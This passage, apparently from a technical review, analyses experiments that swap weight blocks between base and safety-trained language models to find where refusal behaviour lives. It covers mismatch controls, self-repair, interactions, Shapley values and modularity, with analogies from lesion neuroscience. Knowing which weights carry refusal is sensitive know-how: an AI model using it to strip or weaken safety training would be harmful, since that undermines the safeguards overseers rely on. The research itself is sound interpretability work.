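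Small differences in coordinates can matter more than they seem to. Suppose the transplanted MLP detects harm by reading the stream along a direction u. In the base model the harm signal lies along a slightly different direction v, and the cosine similarity between u and v is 0.98. The MLP then reads

0.98 × (signal along v) + 0.20 × (signal along w)

where w is the direction at right angles to v that makes up the rest of u. The MLP loses only 2 per cent of the harm signal but also picks up a fifth of whatever the base model keeps along w. If w is usually quiet, this does no harm. If it carries something ten times as strong as the harm signal, such as the language of the text, the interference will be about twice as strong as the signal.

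Garbled input may be worse than none. Farah and McClelland also cut the connections from the name units to the visual units, but left the units intact. When they cut 80 per cent of these connections, the network matched 66 per cent of the names of nonliving things to the right picture. When they cut nearly all of them, it matched 80 per cent. They suggest that the few remaining connections fed noise into the visual units, which interfered with help from the functional units. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the explanation makes sense.

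A failed transplant therefore does not establish that the block has no role in refusal. That is one possible explanation, but the copied weights may instead depend on trained weights elsewhere, as in the AND version of the two-block toy model. Or they may contribute to refusal in the safety-trained model but be disrupted by the base model's residual stream.

The disruption is probably modest for closely related models. Zhao and colleagues' layer swaps in OLMo2 hardly changed scores on a broad knowledge test. The disruption may be greater for Zong and colleagues' Llama pair if the two models differ by all of Meta's instruction training, and poor fit between a swapped block and the surrounding network could explain some of the near-total failure of single blocks there.

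### Controls for mismatch

The simplest control is to test the hybrid's general ability on harmless tasks. Loss on ordinary text is a more sensitive measure than benchmark accuracy, because a hybrid can become less certain of every answer without changing many of them. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* shows how easily a coarse test can miss damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, deleting one component in a single layer caused no detectable language symptoms. Deleting a quarter of the gate weights in several layers at once left 41 per cent of the answers stuck in repetition, compared with 2 per cent when key weights were deleted in the same way.

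Good general ability in a hybrid doesn't rule out mismatch. The hybrid could write fluently and answer factual questions but still fail to carry the one signal that refusal depends on from one layer to the next.

Random changes of equal norm show how much disruption to expect from a swap. Shuffling the entries of Δθ is one way to make them, but it gives too low a baseline. For an input vector with 4,096 entries, a random change to a matrix moves the output only 1/64 as far as an equally large change concentrated on that input (64 is the square root of 4,096). Training changes are likely to fall somewhere in between. A fairer control for a matrix that writes to the stream is

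ΔW′ = QΔW

where ΔW is the trained change and Q is a random rotation. Rotation preserves length, so ΔW′ moves the output exactly as far as ΔW does for every input, but in a meaningless direction. If the real transplant harms general ability about as much as ΔW′ does, the later layers are probably treating its output as noise.

Gradual interpolation can show whether a block fails because of its surroundings. Let t be the fraction of the way that all the *other* weights have moved from the base model to the safety-trained one, and define

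C(t) = R(block trained, rest at t) − R(block base, rest at t)

At t = 0, this is the gain from an ordinary transplant, and at t = 1 it is the drop from a reverse transplant. If a block does nothing at t = 0 but clearly adds refusals at t = 0.3, the failed transplant was a poor guide to its role. The researcher can also copy the block's own change gradually. If refusals rise at first and then fall while the loss on ordinary text climbs, the full transplant probably does damage that hides a real effect.

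Interpolation can't distinguish a missing partner from garbled input, since raising t fixes both, but activation patching can help. If the base model doesn't refuse when given the safety-trained block's weights, but does refuse when given that block's output from the safety-trained model, the later base layers can use the output. The problem is then in the input the block receives.

These controls make a hybrid easier to interpret, but it is still artificial. *Artificial Aphasias* used graded damage and got similar results when it replaced weights with their average instead of zero. The researchers still treat their findings as a stress test rather than a description of what each part normally does, because a lesion can put a model into states that never occurred in training.

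### Self-repair: the Hydra effect and after

Even when every part fits, later parts may offset a change to an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer. When they did this to layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to that answer than before.

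Late MLPs also contributed. In the intact model they lowered the score of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer's support for that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. This happened even though the model had trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backup. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them.

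Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

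They traced perhaps 30 per cent of it to a part that researchers often ignore. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old score is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half the lost direct effect, even though no other head or MLP has responded. A block swap that changes the size of the residual stream would have a similar side effect.

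### Every ablation is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair is already happening before anything is removed. They also argue that deletion, or ablation, can't show what kind of response is happening, because it tests only one amount of disruption. A part that switches on only after damage and a part that always responds in proportion to its input may look the same after a single deletion, so the researchers varied the amount of disruption.

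Researchers asked four instruction-trained models from different families whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer.

Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The dose λ sets the neuron's activation on the first statement:

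a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, with m = [a(x) + a(x′)]/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. A dose of +1 leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, a value that doesn't distinguish the two statements. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, the value for the false statement.

Deleting the neuron sets its activation to 0, which in this example is a dose of −2. This removes the signal that the statement is true and also pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement. For a pair with activations of 5 and 3, the same deletion is a dose of −4. Someone who deletes the neuron on many prompts therefore gives each prompt a different dose without knowing it. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts brings the average dose close to 0, but the dose still varies from pair to pair.

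Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer at each dose. They set the core to the chosen dose and recorded how far the model preferred the right answer. They ran it again with one later unit's activation replaced by its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The drop in preference is the unit's contribution E, which is negative if the unit was working against the right answer. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that

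E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is a fixed slope that describes how the unit responds to the core, and "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

For a made-up counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3, the contribution is −2 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. The unit responds to the core in the same way throughout, but its opposition is easier to miss while the core is working normally. A researcher who saw only the first and last figures might therefore wrongly think the unit had switched on to replace the lost signal.

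Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. To test the straight line, the researchers fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the line is inaccurate for many ordinary deletions. The slopes were also partly predictable from the weights, since units whose input weights lined up with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

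This is good evidence against an emergency switch in these units, since a switch would give a flat line followed by a jump. It also fits the late MLPs in the Hydra experiments, whose counteracting effect faded as the effect they counteracted disappeared. Finally, it removes McGrath and colleagues' puzzle about why a model would develop protection against a kind of damage it never suffers in use.

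But Ahmad and colleagues go too far in presenting this as the single explanation of self-repair. They chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, so their sample doesn't show how common counterweights are in general. The law also needs separate "own" values for true and false statements, and without them its predictions fail for the Mistral model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked, compared with perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, so self-repair may have different mixtures of causes under different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues did test the law on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

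Refusal is even further from what the main experiments measured, which was one word, "true" or "false". A refusal develops over a whole answer, in which each word becomes input for the next. A hybrid might begin to comply and then refuse two sentences later, and a slope measured at the first word would miss this recovery.

### Relearning is different

Patients' brains change over the months or years of recovery. Brain scans often show new activity in the undamaged hemisphere, which Fischer-Baum and Campana explain is hard to interpret. A healthy region may have taken over the lost function, or the patient may be relying more on an existing pathway, such as a weaker route for reading in the right hemisphere. The new activity may also be interfering with recovery. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, disrupting the undamaged hemisphere with magnetic pulses improved the speech of people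 with aphasia, but other patients lost their recovered abilities when a second stroke damaged that hemisphere.

A hybrid can't relearn anything, because its weights stay fixed after the swap. Any compensation must come from connections that already exist. This is an advantage over studying patients, whose performance may reflect both the damage and what they have learned since. Researchers can also reproduce the second stroke simply: if a model still refuses after a reverse transplant of block A, they can replace block B as well and see whether the remaining refusals disappear.

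A researcher could easily lose this advantage by briefly training the hybrid on harmless text to make its parts fit together. That training could also revive a dormant ability to refuse or weaken the refusals that the transplant had added. The researcher would have to give the unmodified base model the same training for comparison.

### Which way the errors run

Mismatch usually makes a hybrid refuse less often, so transplants understate how sufficient a block is, and reverse transplants overstate how necessary it is.

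Counterweights make a reverse transplant understate how much of a refusal signal a block produces. Suppose a block adds 10 units to the signal, and later counterweights subtract 0.4 units for every unit they receive. The net effect is 6 units, and that is what a reverse transplant removes. An engineer deciding which weights to freeze needs this net figure, because it is what the model would actually lose, but it is 4 units less than the block itself produces.

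The result of a transplant depends on whether the base model has the same counterweights. If it does, the gain is again 6. If safety training created them, the base model lacks them and the gain is 10, more than the block's net effect in the safety-trained model. Ahmad and colleagues report that the base versions of their four models responded the same way as the instruction-trained ones, which suggests that counterweights for truth judgements come from earlier training. Whether this is also true of refusal is unknown.

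| Cause | Transplant | Reverse transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Understates sufficiency | Overstates necessity |
| Counterweights in both models | Understates the block's own output | Understates the block's own output |
| Counterweights only in the safety-trained model | Overstates the block's net effect there | Understates the block's own output |
| Another trained block can do the same job | No bias | Hides the block's contribution |
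| Relearning | None while weights are fixed | None while weights are fixed |

The controls therefore matter much more for failed transplants and damaging reverse transplants than for the opposite results. A transplant that produces refusals has worked despite any mismatch, although it may have triggered an ability that the base model already had. A reverse transplant that leaves refusal intact is good evidence that the model can refuse without what training added to that block, although the trained block may still contribute when it is present.

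In Zong and colleagues' large DeepSeek transplants, the hybrid with safety-trained attention refused 8 of 100 harmful prompts, which gives an estimate of 0.92 for the necessity of the MLPs together with the few leftover weights. That estimate is too high if the hybrid lost some refusals because its parts fit together poorly. Counting incoherent answers separately would limit the uncertainty. For example, if 10 of the other 92 answers were incoherent and the rest were clear attempts to comply, the necessity would lie between 0.82 and 0.92.

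## Interaction: why block effects do not add up

A sufficiency score describes a hybrid that has one trained block and nothing else from the safety-trained model. To know what two blocks do together, we also need their interaction:

I(A, B) = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

Here f is the number of refusals, and the brackets list the trained blocks. If the two effects add up, I is 0. In the AND version of the earlier two-block model, which refuses only when both blocks are trained, I is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so the blocks are complementary. In the OR version, where either trained block is enough, I is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so they are redundant.

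Reverse transplants give the same number in another form:

I(A, B) = loss(A) + loss(B) − loss(AB)

The loss from a set of blocks is the number of refusals that disappear when base weights replace those blocks in the fine-tuned model. When two blocks cooperate, adding both fine-tuned blocks to the base model produces more refusals than the two separate additions combined, but the loss from replacing both is smaller than the two separate losses combined.

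Deleting any one input to an AND gate already breaks it, so deleting several together has a smaller effect than the sum of the separate deletions. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes deleting features three at a time from a transformer trained on biological cell data. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1 per cent of cases and larger in only 0.14 per cent. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once, but AND gates would produce exactly this pattern.

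### Every combination of layers 8 to 11

For the DeepSeek pair, Zong and colleagues copied the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 in all 15 possible combinations. The table gives refusals out of 30, with the interaction for each pair of layers in brackets. The filter sets f(none) to 0.

| Layers copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
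| 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 8, 9 | 2 (−2) | 3 (−5) | 2 (−9) |
| 8, 10 | 7 (+2) | 0 (−6) | 3 (−7) |
| 8, 11 | 4 (0) | 4 (−5) | 6 (−5) |
| 9, 10 | 4 (+1) | 2 (−2) | 4 (−5) |
| 9, 11 | 3 (+1) | 2 (−5) | 4 (−6) |
| 10, 11 | 4 (+1) | 3 (−2) | 4 (−5) |
| 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 8, 9, 11 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 8, 10, 11 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Layers 8 and 10 seem to reinforce each other on TwinPrompt, with 7 refusals when swapped together compared with a total of 5 (3 + 2) when swapped separately. Layers 8 and 9 seem to interfere with each other on AdvBench, with 2 refusals when swapped together compared with a total of 11 (6 + 5) when swapped separately.

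An interaction combines the noise of several counts, so its error is large. For layers 8 and 10 on TwinPrompt, the standard error is about 3 refusals, so +2 is indistinguishable from 0. The −9 on AdvBench looks more reliable, at nearly three standard errors from 0, but it is the most extreme of 18 interactions. Its standard error also treats the base model's zero as exact. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this because the usual formula gives a score of zero an error bar of zero width, although another run might well give a different score.

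Suppose the base model refused 4 of the 30 AdvBench prompts on every later run, and copying one or two layers had no effect. Every single layer and every pair would then score about 4, and the formula with f(none) set to 0 would give 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 for every pair. The actual AdvBench values run from −9 to −5, and all the SGXSTest values are also negative. Much of this apparent redundancy could therefore come from the missing baseline.

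Within each collection, the 15 hybrids differ no more than chance would explain if they all had the same refusal rate (chi-squared tests give p-values of about 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3). The only pattern that stands out is that copying more layers tends to produce more refusals. Across all 90 prompts, single layers averaged 10.0 refusals, pairs 10.2 and triples 14.0, while the full block produced 20. So the layers affect refusals, but the table can't show which of them reinforce each other. Reliably detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points when refusal rates are near 20 per cent would take about 500 prompts, or somewhat fewer if the hybrids were compared prompt by prompt.

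### Single blocks against the whole MLP stack

A larger comparison sets the full MLP transplant against the summed results of the four-layer blocks. A plain sum is a poor standard, because it can exceed the number of prompts, and a hybrid can refuse a prompt only once. If each block had its own independent chance of causing a refusal, the expected number on 30 prompts would be

30 × [1 − (1 − c₁/30)(1 − c₂/30) …]

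where each c is one block's count.

| Pair and collection | Sum of single blocks | Expected if independent | All MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, TwinPrompt | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| DeepSeek, SGXSTest | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, AdvBench | 47 | 25 | 27 |
| DeepSeek, larger set (of 100) | 51–57 | 41–45 | 61 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 1 | 17 |

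On TwinPrompt, the refusal counts for the separate DeepSeek blocks sum to 25, while all the MLPs together produce 19. This gap need not mean that the blocks are partly redundant, because independent blocks would also produce almost exactly 19. The sum also counts the base model's own refusals seven times, once per block. If the base model refused just one of the 30 prompts, the blocks would add 25 − 7 = 18 refusals separately and 19 − 1 = 18 together, so their effects would add up exactly. On the larger set, where the ceiling of 100 is further away, the blocks seem to have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

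The Llama result is much clearer. Eight blocks produced 21 refusals on TwinPrompt when swapped together, but only three in total when swapped one at a time. The base model's own refusals can't explain this difference, because most of the single-block hybrids refused nothing.

Blocks can appear to cooperate in the refusal counts even when no block's computation depends on another's. Suppose each of the eight blocks adds 1 to a warning signal, and the model refuses when the signal reaches 6. The contributions add up inside the network, but the model never refuses with any five blocks and always refuses with any six. A continuous measure, such as Weng and colleagues' refusal score, would help distinguish such a threshold from dependence between the blocks' computations.

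The filter reveals another large interaction in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues selected 30 SGXSTest prompts that the complete safety-trained model refused. Copying all the MLPs produced 4 refusals, and copying all the attention produced none. The other 26 must need MLPs and attention together, or some of the weights in neither group, which include the vectors that represent each token at the input. If the base was the plain pretrained model, its vectors for the markers between a user's message and the reply may have had little useful meaning. The figure of 26 is probably slightly high, since the safety-trained model might not refuse all 30 again, but even 25 refusals on a second run would leave 21 to explain. Testing a hybrid with trained MLPs, trained attention and the base model's remaining weights would show which explanation is right.

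### Does the last block reduce refusals?

These are the refusal counts at each step of Zong and colleagues' greedy searches:

| Blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
| DeepSeek, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | – |
| DeepSeek, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | – |
| DeepSeek, larger set (of 100) | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | – |
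| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

Five of the six searches on the small collections include a drop in refusal, and Zong and colleagues conclude that adding a trained block can reduce it. The largest of these drops, from 24 to 19 on TwinPrompt, is within sampling error, but they treat the drop from 64 to 61 on the larger set as confirmation.

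The search makes a drop at the end likely because it keeps the better of two hybrids at the sixth step but has only one to test at the seventh. If two hybrids each have a true refusal rate of 62 per cent, the better of their scores on 100 prompts will, by chance, average up to 2.7 points above 62. The fall from 64 to 61 is therefore about what we would expect if the last block had no effect. On 30 prompts, the average chance gain is at most 1.4 refusals, which explains only part of the fall from 24 to 19. Across the three small DeepSeek collections, however, the total fell only from 66 refusals with six blocks to 63 with seven.

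The other drops are weak evidence too. In three of the five searches, the refusal count never fell by more than one at a step. In the Llama search on SGXSTest, the count went from 2 to 8 and then to 4, so a single score of 8 that was high by chance would explain both the rise and the fall.

Refusals do vary this much between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, close to Zong and colleagues' 0.6, between 11 and 20 per cent of prompts received different labels (refusal, partial answer or compliance) depending on the seed. Prompts that a model answered more often were less stable. Hybrids that refuse some prompts and answer others are therefore likely to vary more than a model that nearly always refuses.

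Some evidence also suggests that blocks trained together push the output in the same direction. *Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026) reports an experiment that updated neighbouring blocks of an image model using the same training signal. In at least 98.6 per cent of cases, the two updates shifted the output in similar directions. But this was a single training step in an image model, and safety training takes many steps.

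### When a second lesion restores a function

The safety-trained DeepSeek model refuses all 30 TwinPrompt prompts. Resetting everything except the MLPs to base weights reduces this to 19 refusals, but also resetting the MLPs of layers 0 to 3 raises it to 24. If the difference between 24 and 19 were real, it would closely resemble a famous finding about brain damage, since a second loss of trained weights partly reverses the effect of the first.

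James Sprague reported the equivalent in cats in 1966, in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*. Removing a large area of cortex on one side of the brain blinded a cat in the opposite half of its visual field, and researchers had thought this blindness was permanent. But sight returned when Sprague also removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side. He concluded that the remaining colliculus could still support vision, but the one he removed had been inhibiting it.

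Kapur, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Positive Clinical Neuroscience*, use the term double-hit recovery for cases where a second brain injury reverses a deficit caused by the first. It is one kind of paradoxical facilitation, in which damage to the nervous system improves performance. In one patient they describe, a stroke in the right parietal lobe caused neglect of the left side of space, and a later stroke in the left frontal lobe made the neglect disappear.

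Sprague was right that inhibition was involved but probably wrong that it came from the colliculus. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a later experiment that inactivated the colliculus with ibotenic acid, which affects nerve cells but spares the fibres that pass between them. This did not restore orienting. The inhibition seems to come from elsewhere, through fibres that run through the colliculus, and Sprague's surgery had cut those fibres too. A block swap has the same weakness, since copying a layer's whole MLP also copies any weights in it that suppress refusal.

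Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found such an effect in a network small enough to explain completely. The network played Space Invaders, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. Deleting one connection, from neuron 0 back to itself, did more harm than any other single deletion. Yet deleting neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

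Neuron 0 represented "no action". Neuron −4 excited it, while neuron 0's connection to itself inhibited it. Deleting this self-connection made neuron 0 win too often, and the player froze. Deleting the input from neuron −4 as well restored normal play. Deleting that input alone had made almost no difference, so testing one part at a time could not have revealed its role.

A hybrid could have a similar arrangement, with one block promoting compliance and another suppressing it. A poor fit between trained and base blocks could also produce a paradoxical recovery, even if no part was trained to suppress refusal.

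### Sharing out the credit

When effects don't add up, a block's apparent importance depends on which other blocks are already in place. Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by averaging over every possible order of adding the blocks:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [f(earlier blocks and i) − f(earlier blocks)]

On TwinPrompt, swapping layer 8 alone gives 3 refusals, swapping layer 10 alone gives 2, and swapping both gives 7. If layer 8 is swapped first, it adds 3 refusals and layer 10 adds the other 4. If layer 10 is swapped first, it adds 2 and layer 8 adds 5. The Shapley values average over the two orders, giving (3 + 5)/2 = 4 for layer 8 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for layer 10. They sum to 7, and each layer gets half of the interaction, which is 7 − 3 − 2 = 2. In general, Shapley values always sum to f(all) − f(none), interchangeable blocks get equal values, and a block that never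 changes the result gets zero.

*Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004) introduced this calculation, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, for experiments that damage several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag applied it to their game-playing network. They found that neuron 0 was the most influential and that the input from neuron −4 had a large negative value.

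Because Zong and colleagues tested every combination of layers 8 to 11, their table allows an exact calculation. They single out layer 8, which alone produced 14 refusals across the three collections, compared with 9, 7 and 10 for layers 9, 10 and 11. The Shapley values, which divide up the full block's 20 refusals, are much closer:

| Layer | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
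| 8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Each total has a standard error of about 1.8, so layer 8 does not clearly stand out. An error in f(none) would not affect this ranking, because it would change all four values by the same amount.

The method can also handle large language models if researchers sample the combinations. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. They ranked the 256 experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then deleted some and tested the model on school mathematics problems. Deleting the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, and deleting one high-ranked expert reduced it by about as much. Deleting only the lowest-ranked expert slightly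 improved accuracy.

A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide how much a block's effect depends on which other blocks are present. In both the AND and OR versions of the two-block model, each block has a Shapley value of ½. But losing one block destroys refusal in the AND version and changes nothing in the OR version, so an engineer could not rely on Shapley values to decide which weights to protect. Similarly, layer 10's value of 2.6 on TwinPrompt combines a gain of 4 refusals when the layer is added to layer 8 with a loss of 2 when it is added to layers 8 and 11, though both numbers are noisy.

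Fakhar and Hilgetag say single deletion gave biased results because it missed neuron 0. That is fair if the aim is to understand how the network works. But single deletion correctly shows that the network can do without neuron 0 when the rest of the network is intact. Reporting the interactions alongside the Shapley values keeps both kinds of information.

### Testing all 128 hybrids

Seven MLP blocks allow only 2⁷ = 128 hybrids, counting the base model and the full MLP transplant. A greedy search tests 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 of them. It can easily miss two blocks that help only when transplanted together. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might find better combinations.

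Testing all 128 combinations of the seven blocks on 100 prompts would produce 12,800 answers per run, too many to read comfortably by hand but manageable with a grading model. The results would give exact Shapley values for those answers. They would also show the interaction of any two blocks in 32 settings, one for each combination of the other five. With 30 prompts, random variation in the answers can give a single interaction a standard error of up to 5.5 refusals. Averaging over the 32 settings reduces that to at most about 1. A larger and more varied set of prompts would still be worth using, because averaging doesn't make the 30 prompts more representative.

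Treating all the attention weights as one more block would double the number of hybrids to 256, or to 512 for the Llama pair, which has eight MLP blocks. That experiment could show how many trained MLP blocks a hybrid needs before trained attention adds refusals.

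## Modularity: whether there is a stable safety region to find

A block would be a module in a loose sense if its effect stayed the same whatever else the researcher copied. The four-layer MLP blocks in Zong and colleagues' Llama pair don't look like modules in this sense, since they caused almost no refusals alone but many together. Refusal could still have a module of a different shape, such as a few million weights scattered over many layers. Several research groups have looked for such a set of weights, which they call a safety region. Whether they have found one depends partly on what counts as a module.

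### Senses of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a demanding standard for modules in 1983. As Bullinaria summarises it, they are hard-wired, innate and encapsulated (closed to outside information). Max Coltheart defined modules in 1985 so that they had none of these properties.

Safety training could not give a transformer a module in Fodor's sense, because such modules are innate and encapsulated. Anything the training adds is learned, and the shared residual stream rules out encapsulation. Under a looser sense of "module", researchers can still test how much one part's contribution depends on the others. This dependence is a matter of degree, and it can change with the size of the part. Bullinaria, a self-described cynic on this subject, suggests that researchers avoid the word altogether and just describe their models and how well they fit the data.

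### Shallice's list

Tim Shallice, who named the resource artefact, also listed systems that have no modules but can still produce dissociations when damaged. Bullinaria mentions three of them: topographic maps, overlapping processing regions and coupled systems.

The visual cortex is a topographic map, in which neighbouring places handle neighbouring parts of the visual field. Damage in two places can blind a person to two different parts of the field, which is a double dissociation even though no boundary divides the cortex between them. Overlapping regions can also produce one. If one task uses units 1 to 60 of a 100-unit system and another uses units 41 to 100, losing the first 40 harms only the first task and losing the last 40 harms only the second, yet the tasks share 20 units. In a coupled system, the parts keep influencing one another, as the visual and functional units do in Farah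 and McClelland's network.

There might be a gradual transition between the weights that matter for refusing drug requests and those that matter for refusing requests about trafficking. Two blocks could then affect different kinds of refusal even though the model has no separate module for either kind.

### The dispute over simulated damage

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a double dissociation in a neural network with no separable components. The network read 40 words aloud by converting letters into a meaning and the meaning into sounds. It modelled two patients with opposite patterns of reading. One read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while the other read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

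Bullinaria explains why the network showed both patterns. The network represented each word's meaning as a set of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. A group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the right meaning, and concrete words relied on these units more than abstract words did. Removing connections to the clean-up units therefore mainly harmed concrete words, while removing connections from the letters to the next layer mainly harmed abstract ones. Both sites contributed to reading both kinds of word, but in different proportions.

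Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a simpler network with 16 hidden units. The network had to copy strings of eight binary digits, but flip the last three digits for 32 of the 256 possible strings. The table shows some of its errors after different kinds of damage.

| Damage | Errors on ordinary strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
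| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights rescaled equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but single units and connections still had a large influence, and Bullinaria and Chater doubted that the double dissociations would survive in bigger networks. Their later work, which Bullinaria reviews, supported this doubt. As they added hidden units, the losses that mainly affected ordinary strings disappeared, leaving only a single dissociation in which exceptions were more fragile than regular items.

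The reason is that an output depends on a sum of many contributions. Bullinaria measures each one as a share of the total:

C = one connection's contribution / sum of all contributions to that output

If C is near or above 1, removing one connection can reverse the output. If every C is small, damage degrades all the outputs gradually, and the items the network learned least well fail first. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions exceeded the total, but with 100 hidden units very few did. Bullinaria advises using tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of units.

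Bullinaria later found an exception even to this rule, producing a double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units by showing it irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones. Light damage then mainly affected the regular items, and heavy damage mainly affected the irregular ones. A full crossover also required two kinds of damage at carefully chosen strengths, so this effect probably doesn't explain most real cases.

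The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Plaut damaged two sites that did different jobs, while Bullinaria and Chater looked for opposite effects within one undifferentiated layer. Bullinaria concludes that the only remaining disagreement is whether to call Plaut's two sites modules. They are different parts with different roles, but they are not modules if a module must serve only one task.

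Plaut found that lesions of equal size varied enough in their effects to raise concerns about single-patient studies. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) reports applying 1,000 random lesions to each of several simulated subjects. On average, a double dissociation between living and nonliving things required a modular structure, but selecting rare lesions from each thousand produced one in both network designs. A researcher who tests many blocks and reports the two most striking could be misled in the same way.

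### What this suggests for large models

A language model has far more units than any of these networks, so we would expect damage spread evenly through it to produce only single dissociations. The equivalent for safety training is to shrink the whole weight difference, Δθ, gradually to zero. Some trained behaviours will disappear before others just because they are more fragile, and the order in which they disappear is a useful baseline for block swaps. If a reverse transplant removes behaviours in the same order, the result gives no reason to think the block has a special role.

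But a transformer also has distinct layers and sublayers, so damaging a chosen block is closer to Plaut's experiment. A large network can also contain neurons whose individual contributions are not small, such as Ahmad and colleagues' one or two core neurons. Researchers could calculate something like C for refusal from each neuron's share of the push towards refusing.

A network can have modules even if damaging it doesn't reveal them. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with two modules of 100 units each and another 200 units outside them. Damage to 10 random units misses a given module about 5 per cent of the time, while damage to 40 misses it about once in 200,000 times. Block swaps are not random, but swapping a four-layer block could easily change both modules if their weights are scattered through the network.

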